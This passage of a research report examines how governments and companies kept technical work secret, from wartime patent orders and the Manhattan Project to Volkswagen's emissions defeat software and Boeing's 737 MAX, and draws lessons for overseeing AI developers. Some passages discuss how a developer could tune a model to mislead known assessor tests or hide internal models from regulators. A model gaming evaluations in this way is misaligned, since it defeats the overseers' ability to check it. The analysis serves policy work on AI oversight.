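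*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. Inventions placed under an order in 1941 stayed secret for years and those from early 1945 for months, so Gross could compare inventions hidden for different lengths of time, after allowing for differences between technical fields and filing years. Government archives identify 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Gross excluded patents from the atomic bomb project, which remained secret after the others became public.

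Companies that had received many secrecy orders in a field became less likely to patent in it after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government research contracts reacted most strongly. Among inventors without such contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after Gross compared each with open patents from the same field and year. The missing citations would mainly have come from inventions made three or four years later. Secrecy seems to have delayed a generation of follow-up work without making people forget the original ideas.

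Gross also examined the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10% of the new chemical terms from patents that officials had not reviewed for secrecy appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of those from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. This suggests that the secrecy orders kept some products off the market, although Du Pont may have sold substitutes under other names.

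The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and measured how often later patents and books used them. Use of the words from secret patents jumped in 1945, when the orders began to end, with no similar rise before then. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no similar jump in books. However, the test can detect only what reached print, so it would miss a foreign spy who copied a secret application.

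Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and open patents is misleading. Gross avoids much of this problem by comparing inventions kept secret for different lengths of time, but his results would still be wrong if officials had changed their standards during the war. He finds little sign that they did. Patents did not list the earlier patents they built on until 1947, so the citation data miss some wartime research. Companies that stopped patenting may also have continued to invent in private, although Gross thinks this less likely because the smallest companies reacted most.

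Unlike most evidence on secrecy, this study has only a small selection problem, because the government kept lists of what it had hidden and later released most of it. Even so, two cryptography inventions on the wartime lists remained secret until 2000.

### Stronger protection for trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that a company protects by keeping it confidential. The law punishes people who steal it but not competitors who discover it independently. American states have strengthened their trade secret laws at different times, so economists can compare companies in states that had already done so with companies in states that had not.

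*Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) examined how companies changed their disclosures when state courts adopted the "inevitable disclosure doctrine". It lets a court stop employees from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead them to use their old employer's secrets. When departing employees can no longer take information to a rival, a company has more to lose by publishing it. Companies in states that adopted the doctrine responded by revealing less about who their customers were. They cut back more in industries that were more volatile or where new competitors were a threat.

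A company with more to hide may also disclose more about other things. *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency* (Glaeser, 2018) measured how much companies relied on trade secrets from their annual reports and later lawsuits. It also used the dates on which states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that strengthened protection. Companies that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less information that competitors could use, but more information of other kinds. Someone who counted only how much these companies published could have thought they were becoming more open.

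Stronger protection can also encourage companies to sell more products. Competitors can take a product apart to learn how it works. *Secrecy and Patents* predicts that if the law makes this less likely, a company will patent fewer technologies but bring more products to market. Similarly, better protection against distillation might lead an AI developer to release a model it would otherwise have kept for internal use, while explaining less about how it built the model.

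Customer names are much less sensitive than the abilities of an unreleased AI model, and public filings do not show what companies told regulators in private. The timing of the legal changes also does not fully prove cause and effect, because a state may strengthen its law when its companies are already becoming more secretive. Still, both studies found that companies selectively withheld the information their competitors would value most.

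### Which results apply to AI developers

The trade-secret studies are probably a better guide to AI developers than the patent studies. An inventor who publishes a patent application can win a monopoly, but a developer that announces an internal model gains no exclusive right to what the model can do. The high rate of voluntary publication among inventors is therefore little reason to expect the same of developers. Glaeser's finding applies more directly, because a developer could respond to pressure for openness with long documents about its safety principles while leaving out how far AI has accelerated its research. Regulators could avoid this by specifying which facts they want, such as what the best internal model can do and when staff began using it.

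Some effects that count as benefits in patent research could be dangers in an AI race. More citations mean that other people are building on an idea, and the 4% rise in research spending could partly reflect companies trying to catch up with rivals. Hegde and colleagues did not try to separate this from other reasons for spending more. Both effects are usually welcome for medicines or engines, but publishing methods could make it harder for AI developers to keep to an agreed pace, as Bostrom's argument about openness suggests. But publication might also lower risk by reducing duplication, since two companies that run the same dangerous experiment take the risk twice.

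In both patent studies, an inventor who wanted a patent had to describe the invention to a government office, and the change in law affected only when the public could read that description. An AI developer can hide a model from the government as well as the public. None of the studies measured whether secrecy made accidents more likely, or whether an official who knew about a danger would have prevented one.

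Gross's results do bear on what happens after a developer tells officials. The patent office held thousands of technical secrets for up to five years, apparently without much reaching print. This gives some support to the confidential reports that Ding and Charnock and colleagues favour, because it suggests that a government can receive sensitive information without passing it to the whole industry. But the office could threaten inventors with prison during a war, and it did not have to protect its files from modern hackers. Its reviewers also tended to leave secrecy orders in place when unsure, and a government that received developers' secrets might likewise keep them from the public for longer than safety required.

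Disclosure would also have to be much faster. An 18-month wait was a large improvement for patents, but it is three times as long as OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before releasing it. With that delay, rivals and officials would learn about most models after customers had already tried them. In the worked example of pacing with hidden AI tools, secretly racing became worthwhile once the lag reached about six months.

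Researchers could test more directly how visibility affects an AI race by changing the game that Domingos and Han used. One group of players would see their rival's past moves, as in the original, and a second group would see them only after several rounds. A third group could include an official who sees every move and can stop the race, while rivals still could not see each other's moves. The 60% risk level would suit this test because a player's best choice at that level depends on what the rival is doing. If the second group chose unsafe development more often than the first, the difference would measure the effect of the delay. The third group would show whether telling only an official could reduce that effect.

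## Government programmes that were kept secret

The atomic bomb patents that Gross left out of his study came from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first nuclear weapons. Historians can now follow that secret almost from beginning to end, along with three other government secrets: the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme, Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear bomb before 1991, and an encryption method that British intelligence discovered and kept to itself.

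### The Manhattan Project

The United States wanted to hide its atomic bomb project from its enemies, Germany and Japan, and from its ally, the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project*, the project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Its workforce and property were comparable to those of the American car industry. Most workers knew only what their own task required. The public found out in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and most Americans were astounded that anything so large had existed.

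The Manhattan Project's official history describes more than 1,500 leaks, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Officials usually reprimanded employees who broke the rules, mentioned the Espionage Act and warned them not to do it again. They relied mainly on employees' patriotism and loyalty to the troops.

The Manhattan Project's security was enough to keep the secret from Germany and Japan. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, records that rumours of the project reached both countries but that none of their spies got inside it. Soviet intelligence did far better, learning in September 1941 that Britain and the United States were discussing a bomb, almost a year before the US Army set up the organisation that built one. Its most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a British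 physicist who passed on detailed designs from Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the weapon. Dividing the work into compartments gave little protection against Fuchs, because he worked in the Theoretical Division and needed to understand the design to do his job. Two other spies, the physicist Theodore Hall and the army machinist David Greenglass, were also at Los Alamos while Fuchs was there, and none of the three knew the others were spying. Most of the project's spies volunteered out of sympathy with communism, not for money.

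The Manhattan Project's managers did not realise how badly they had failed to prevent spying. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, in which officials concluded that they had stopped each spying attempt before much information got out. Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950, and the public did not learn about Theodore Hall's spying until the mid-1990s.

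In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov concluded, without help from any spy, that Western physicists were working on a nuclear weapon and that their governments had classified the research. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* records that he had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He was an army lieutenant when he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals, according to a profile by the magazine Scientific Russia. He wrote to warn Stalin that April.

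Spies had already reported to Moscow seven months before this letter, so its effect is easy to exaggerate. According to the Wilson Center, an American research institute, both scientists and intelligence services prodded Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, later had to plead for more support. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* traces the Kremlin's new interest to the spies' reports, which contradicted an earlier assumption that nobody could build a nuclear weapon in the foreseeable future. This was a clear case of pursuit, set off merely by the news that a rival thought a bomb was possible.

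The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test and with an almost identical design. OSTI's history estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme a few months earlier, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Britain's draft of the treaty had included on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text without them.

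Much of the expanded programme belonged to Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian organisation that made medicines. The cover was convincing because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts the whole programme at about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff by the late 1980s. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the staff at about 70,000. Both staff figures come from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, so neither confirms the other. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) puts the cost at billions of rubles.

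The Soviet government hid the programme from most of its own officials as well as from other countries. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, writes that it was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Probably only a few people on the General Staff, which planned the Soviet armed forces, knew that leaders were considering expanding it. One of the six reasons Zilinskas gives for the decision to go ahead is that the leaders had a good chance of keeping it secret.

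Soviet officials also distrusted the United States' 1969 announcement that it was ending its biological weapons programme. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still making such weapons. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence, and a double agent passed on the claim that a covert American programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out about the operation in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's suggestion that such stories may have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax. In a 2014 paper, Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that the false stories did not affect the decision to violate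 the treaty. Both could be right, since the deception might have affected which weapons the Soviets made but not their decision to make them.

The outside world got its first strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military base in the city of Sverdlovsk after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The true number is uncertain, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, as the review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

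A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany published the first brief report that October. As more details emerged, American analysts re-examined satellite images from the spring, now knowing what to look for, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the base.

The false explanation that contaminated meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk lasted for 13 years. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence against this explanation, but he was not persuaded. In 1988 he called the meat story "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. He changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, where tissue from the victims showed that they had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, his team's 1994 paper in *Science*, found that most victims had lived or worked in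 a narrow strip downwind of the base.

Wampler and Blanton report that after the accident, Moscow set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to replace the lost production, and that it could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. According to FAS, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

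Moscow at first continued the deception. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers from the following months. When the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation, the defence minister objected that an exchange of information would contradict everything the Soviet Union had previously said. Soviet officials also misled one another. After Britain and the United States protested in May 1990, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme. According to Leitenberg, Gorbachev nevertheless knew that the programme existed and was illegal, and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders.

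Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, admitted the programme in 1992. He had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. Russia agreed to let foreign experts into its military laboratories, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to denying that the weapons programme existed.

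### Iraq before 1991

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who had access to part of its Tuwaitha research centre. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the 1980s those checks covered only the materials and buildings that a government declared. Baute, who directed the agency's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq did much of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha and escaped detection for a decade.

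A uranium bomb requires enriched uranium, which has an unusually high proportion of the atoms that split most easily. One of Iraq's enrichment methods used large electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it, and commentators regarded it as outdated. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* points out that the technical details were in documents declassified years earlier, so Iraq's secret programme drew on former Manhattan Project secrets. David Kay, who worked on the inspections, estimated in October 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers had taken part. Early estimates of the programme's value were about $5 billion, and later ones were twice that.

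Newspapers had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information, and national governments held what little existed. In April 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers to visit sites, read documents and question people.

Iraq hid what it could of its nuclear programme during the first months of inspections in 1991. Relying on images from other governments, inspectors asked to visit an army barracks where Iraq had taken enrichment equipment, but Iraqi officials obstructed them. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, Iraq sent the UN an account of what it called its "peaceful nuclear programme" on 7 July. Iraq maintained until 21 October that its Al Atheer site produced materials, then conceded that the site was also for weapons work, according to a history by FAS. Inspectors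 made progress by visiting sites unannounced and wiping surfaces to collect microscopic particles of nuclear material.

Inspectors had worked out the broad shape of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and former head of the weapons programmes, fled the country in August 1995. Iraq expected him to reveal what he knew, so it handed over large quantities of documents on enrichment and weapon design. An assessment published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, concluded that Iraq had made major progress on weapon design but still faced significant hurdles to building its first bomb.

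The IAEA's member countries responded with the Additional Protocol of May 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and requires governments to provide more information. Discoveries in South Africa and North Korea also contributed to it, as PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* records. Baute believes that with these powers inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. He is defending his own agency, but the claim is plausible because the work was close to places inspectors already visited. The protocol binds only countries that choose to adopt it, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* explains, but a government planning to cheat has a reason not to adopt it.

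After inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, outsiders overestimated its nuclear programme. For nearly four years they had to rely on satellite images, purchasing records and defectors' stories, and Baute writes that many people accepted the most pessimistic interpretations. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence that the programme had resumed. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own search afterwards did not contradict the inspectors' findings.

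### GCHQ's encryption method

Until the 1970s, two people exchanging coded messages first had to share a secret key, and anyone who intercepted the key could read the messages. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that this step was unnecessary. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a private key for unlocking them, an approach now called public-key cryptography. The keys are mathematically related, but calculating the private key from the public one would take impossibly long. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks devised a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related one in 1974.

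GCHQ classified all of its early work on public-key cryptography. Three researchers, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, did most of the work and needed no large machinery, so it probably cost little more than their salaries. Academics in the United States soon had the same ideas independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method like Williamson's in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced one like Cocks's in 1977.

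GCHQ acknowledged its discoveries in December 1997 by releasing a history that Ellis had written ten years earlier. Ellis had died a few days before the release, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). Diffie accepted that the British had invented the idea in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ did not publish two of Ellis's original 1970 papers until 2016, as The Aperiodical reported in *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

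Schneier argues that GCHQ discovered the mathematics behind public-key cryptography but never understood its importance. An army can pass keys down its chain of command, and its soldiers rarely need to send coded messages to strangers. People doing business with strangers do, but none of them knew about the British work. GCHQ's researchers also missed digital signatures, which use the same mathematics to prove who sent a message. The work Diffie and Hellman published became the foundation of most of the security systems regularly used on the internet, according to *Whitfield Diffie*, a profile by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency.

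### Whether secrecy bought a lasting lead

| Programme | Hidden from | People and cost | How long it stayed secret | What exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the public | 130,000 at peak; $2.2 billion | From the public, until August 1945; Moscow knew of the idea before the project began | Spies and missing journal articles, then the bombings | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
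| Soviet biological weapons after 1971 | Other countries and most Soviet officials | 60,000 to 70,000; billions of rubles | About 8 years until the first strong clue, 18 until a defector described it | An accident, then defectors | Admission in 1992, later withdrawn; military sites still closed in 2014 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Inspectors and other governments | About 27,000; $5 billion to $10 billion | About 10 years | Defeat in war, then inspection | Dismantling and the Additional Protocol |
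| GCHQ's public-key cryptography | Almost everyone outside signals intelligence | Three main researchers; no published cost | 27 years | GCHQ's own announcement | Belated credit |

None of these governments gained a long lead over a determined competitor. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, a lead that might have lasted five or more without Soviet spies. GCHQ's practical methods were two to four years ahead of published research, but it made little use of them. Iraq had no bomb when the war exposed its programme. The Soviet Union built weapons its rivals did not expect, but could not use them to deter an attack without admitting it had them. Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn conclude that the research added nothing to the country's security.

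Secrecy was more useful for avoiding interference than for holding back rivals. Iraq escaped inspection of its secret buildings for a decade, and the Soviet Union could deny breaking the Biological Weapons Convention for most of two decades because no defector had contradicted it. A hidden AI programme might likewise delay regulators more than rivals, who could discover the same methods themselves.

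A lead of a few years could also be worth more in AI than in these older technologies. A developer that produced a new generation of models every six months would produce eight in four years, the gap between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests.

### When silence gives a secret away

Flerov could learn from the journals' silence because he knew what they had published before. Outsiders had no comparable change to notice in the other three programmes, because GCHQ did not normally publish its research, Iraq had declared nuclear research to show visitors, and the Soviet Union had civilian medicine to show them. An AI developer might therefore reveal a breakthrough if its researchers suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, but a developer that had long published very little would give no such clue.

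People can also suspect secret programmes that do not exist. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American biological weapons laboratories, which the US government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas describes a Soviet belief that the United States had closed these laboratories and moved the weapons work to universities and private companies, which no visit to the old sites could disprove. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many people outside the country also treated uncertain intelligence as evidence of a hidden programme. If AI developers agreed to slow down, one that made this mistake might start racing against a rival that was keeping its promise.

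### Spies, defectors, accidents and inspectors

Spies delivered information fastest, but they gave it to a rival. Stalin received the design of the American bomb before the American public knew the project existed. Defectors revealed the most about the Soviet programme, but only after many years, and the British and American governments at first kept Pasechnik's information to themselves. Defectors can also be wrong or dishonest, and Baute warns that they can embellish or invent stories that nobody can check without inspectors on the ground.

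The Sverdlovsk accident could not be hidden completely, but it had more than one possible explanation until investigators could visit the city. The accident alone could not show whether the base was making weapons or doing the defensive research that the treaty allowed. Even the 1994 paper did not settle this, because Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, while American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds.

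In the 1980s, inspectors at Tuwaitha missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme while the government chose which buildings they saw. They uncovered it once a war had given them the right to go almost anywhere, and they also needed other countries' intelligence to know where to look. An assessor who sees only the models an AI developer chooses to show would be in the same position as the inspectors in the 1980s.

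These cases cannot show how often each method works, because of the selection problem. An inspection system that deters a government from starting a secret programme leaves no case for historians to study, and Baute acknowledges that this effect is hard to measure. Three of the four secrets also came out in unusual circumstances, when a government used its weapon, lost a war or fell apart. South Africa is another example. It built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and announced this in 1993, according to Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections there. If the government had stayed silent, other countries might know much less about those weapons. A secret programme in a stable country that never used its results or changed its policy would probably be missing from the historical record.

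The public record is incomplete even for known programmes. Historians have never identified some of the people who spied on the Manhattan Project, and Russia still keeps the documents on its biological weapons decisions classified. When Schneier wrote in 1998, outsiders could not tell whether America's NSA had discovered public-key cryptography first, as it had sometimes claimed.

Small secrets are probably the most underrepresented among known cases. GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography required no factories and killed nobody, and the agency largely chose when to reveal it. A new training method known to a few employees of an AI company would resemble that discovery more than the Manhattan Project, at least until the company needed a lot of computing power to use it.

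## Companies and scientists that hid work from overseers

Private companies cannot classify their work as governments do, and many need official approval before they can sell anything. Volkswagen, Boeing and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui each hid technical work from the people who were supposed to check it. Investigators and journalists later obtained private messages or internal records in all three cases, so we can partly tell what the people involved believed at the time. Some may have hidden the work because they wrongly thought it was safe or justified, an explanation that fits He best and Volkswagen least. Others may have hidden it because honesty would have cost them money.

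### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, which was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of exhaust pollutants. The company wanted to sell the cars as "clean diesel". According to the US Department of Justice's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers realised they could not build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough customers, so they decided to cheat the emissions test.

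American regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the pattern and made the car run cleanly. On the road it cut back the pollution controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software in late 2006. A manager told them to carry on and "not to get caught", according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, and a similar dispute the next year ended the same way. In 2012 some of the cars began breaking down. According to the charging documents, engineers who thought the cheating might be straining the exhaust system explained the software to two senior managers, who encouraged further concealment. In 2014 the engineers made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the steering wheel's angle. The company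 told regulators and customers that this update would improve durability and emissions.

According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*, the company's scheme to cheat on emissions tests ran from about May 2006 to about November 2015 and involved roughly 590,000 cars in the United States. A small team at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment. Its study, published in March 2014, found that some Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests. Regulators then tested the cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For another 18 months, Volkswagen employees answered with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults.

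The university team could test the car without an informant or access to its software because anyone could buy one. Outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model this way. An AI developer that knew exactly which tests an assessor would run could also prepare a model to give a misleading result, so assessors have a reason to vary their tests and keep some private.

Volkswagen's case gives little support to the idea that overconfidence leads to concealment. Its engineers knew that the cars failed the emissions standard. One who pleaded guilty admitted that they designed the cheating software after realising that the engine could not comply, according to the US Department of Justice. They may have been too confident that nobody would catch them, although nobody did for years. Commercial interest is enough to explain why they hid the failure.

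### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose pitch up in certain sharp, high-speed turns. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft.

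Airlines that already flew 737s would save money if their pilots could move to the MAX after a few hours of training on a computer, without time in a flight simulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, would decide how much training pilots needed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing $391 million.

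Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring more scrutiny and training. In a simulator the previous November, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The test result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, airlines or their pilots, though the law did not require Boeing to do so.

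In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at low speeds as well as high ones. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a 2021 settlement in which Boeing admitted the facts, describes what happened next. One FAA group judged whether the aircraft was safe to fly, and another decided what training pilots needed. Boeing told the first group that MCAS now worked across nearly the whole range of flying speeds, but did not tell the second. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, whose team was responsible for informing the training group, noticed the change in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague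 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them about the change.

According to the agreement, the two men deliberately kept the discovery from the training group. The chief technical pilot twice asked the group to leave MCAS out of its report because it operated outside normal flight. The report, published in July 2017, did not mention MCAS or require simulator training. An honest mistake had become a deliberate omission, much as small misstatements grew into larger ones in the accounting cases that Schrand and Zechman studied. But a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so the agreement is evidence of Boeing's admissions and does not establish his guilt.

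On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA's training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after this crash. Airlines kept flying the Boeing 737 MAX, and on 10 March 2019 a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed another 157 people. The United States grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

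The FAA had also relied on Boeing employees to check the aircraft as its representatives. At least four of these representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Safety staff at an AI developer would face the same conflict if a regulator relied on them for information, while an embedded assessor would at least have a different employer.

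Under the 2021 settlement, Boeing owed a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. The US Department of Justice attributed the deception to the two pilots and concluded that senior management had not facilitated it. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, described a "culture of concealment" across the whole programme. The accounts differ partly because prosecutors were examining a specific fraud, while the committee also considered omissions that broke no law.

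The committee's account better explains why warnings did not reach the people who needed them. The chief project engineer told committee staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had struggled with it. Boeing also learned in August 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors did not work on most of the fleet. It planned to wait until 2020 to fix the fault, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it.

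When the settlement came out, a Justice Department official said that Boeing's employees had chosen "the path of profit over candor" (Michigan Public, 2021). Profit explains why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, but hiding the danger was profitable only if a disaster was unlikely. The settlement came to about $2.5 billion, including a penalty equal to Boeing's own estimate of what it saved by avoiding the training. If the settlement were Boeing's only cost, the concealment would have been profitable on average only if the chance of such an outcome was below about 10%. The real threshold was lower, because Boeing also had losses from the grounding that the settlement did not cover.

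Nobody has shown that Boeing's managers made this calculation, but some employees did underrate the danger. In 2016 an engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, although a pilot might end up fighting the system. Boeing's test pilots and other staff also discounted a warning about faulty sensor readings. The case gives moderate support to the claim about overconfidence. Boeing had a commercial reason to say less, and misplaced confidence made that seem safe. The two are hard to separate, because people who will profit from a product also have a reason to believe it is safe.

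The settlement required Boeing to improve how it prevented and detected fraud. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice decided that the company had breached the agreement by failing to do so.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In 2017 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, began using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter human embryos that he planned to bring to birth, which no researcher was known to have tried. He wanted to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. The fathers had HIV, but a standard laboratory procedure already prevented them from passing it on, so critics saw no medical need to take the risk of editing the embryos. Any children could also pass the change to their descendants.

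*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reconstructs what He Jiankui told other people. At a meeting in California in early 2017, he said it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems. Five weeks later, he applied to a hospital's ethics committee for permission to create them. That July, he urged an audience of gene-editing researchers to proceed slowly, without mentioning that his trial was already under way.

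He Jiankui kept the project secret but planned, with a publicist, Ryan Ferrell, to announce the births alongside a scientific paper and an exclusive report by the Associated Press. His ethics application had predicted that the work would be the greatest achievement in the field since in vitro fertilisation, which won a Nobel Prize. But on 26 November 2018 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project after finding descriptions of it that He had posted in an official Chinese register of clinical trials. Twin girls had been born the month before.

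Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing, met him that morning and thought he seemed surprised by the criticism. At dinner, another scholar asked whether he understood the conditions that expert committees had set for such experiments. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied.

One of those committees, convened by the US national academies, had said in 2017 that trials might be permissible under strict conditions, but admitted that its criteria were "necessarily vague". The historian Benjamin Hurlbut argues that scientific leaders helped bring about the experiment by failing to draw a clearer line. Richard Hynes, who helped write the academies' report, replies that nothing in it gave He permission. Both points have some force, since He ignored conditions that most experts thought he plainly failed to meet, but vague criteria make it easier for a confident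 person to decide that he has met them. AI developers that judge their own compliance with broadly worded safety policies could make the same mistake.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that he received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Prosecutors said his team had fabricated an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples, and that two women had given birth to three babies. The South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that the court also found that doctors had implanted the embryos without knowing they had been edited. All three pleaded guilty, but Chinese authorities have released little of the evidence.

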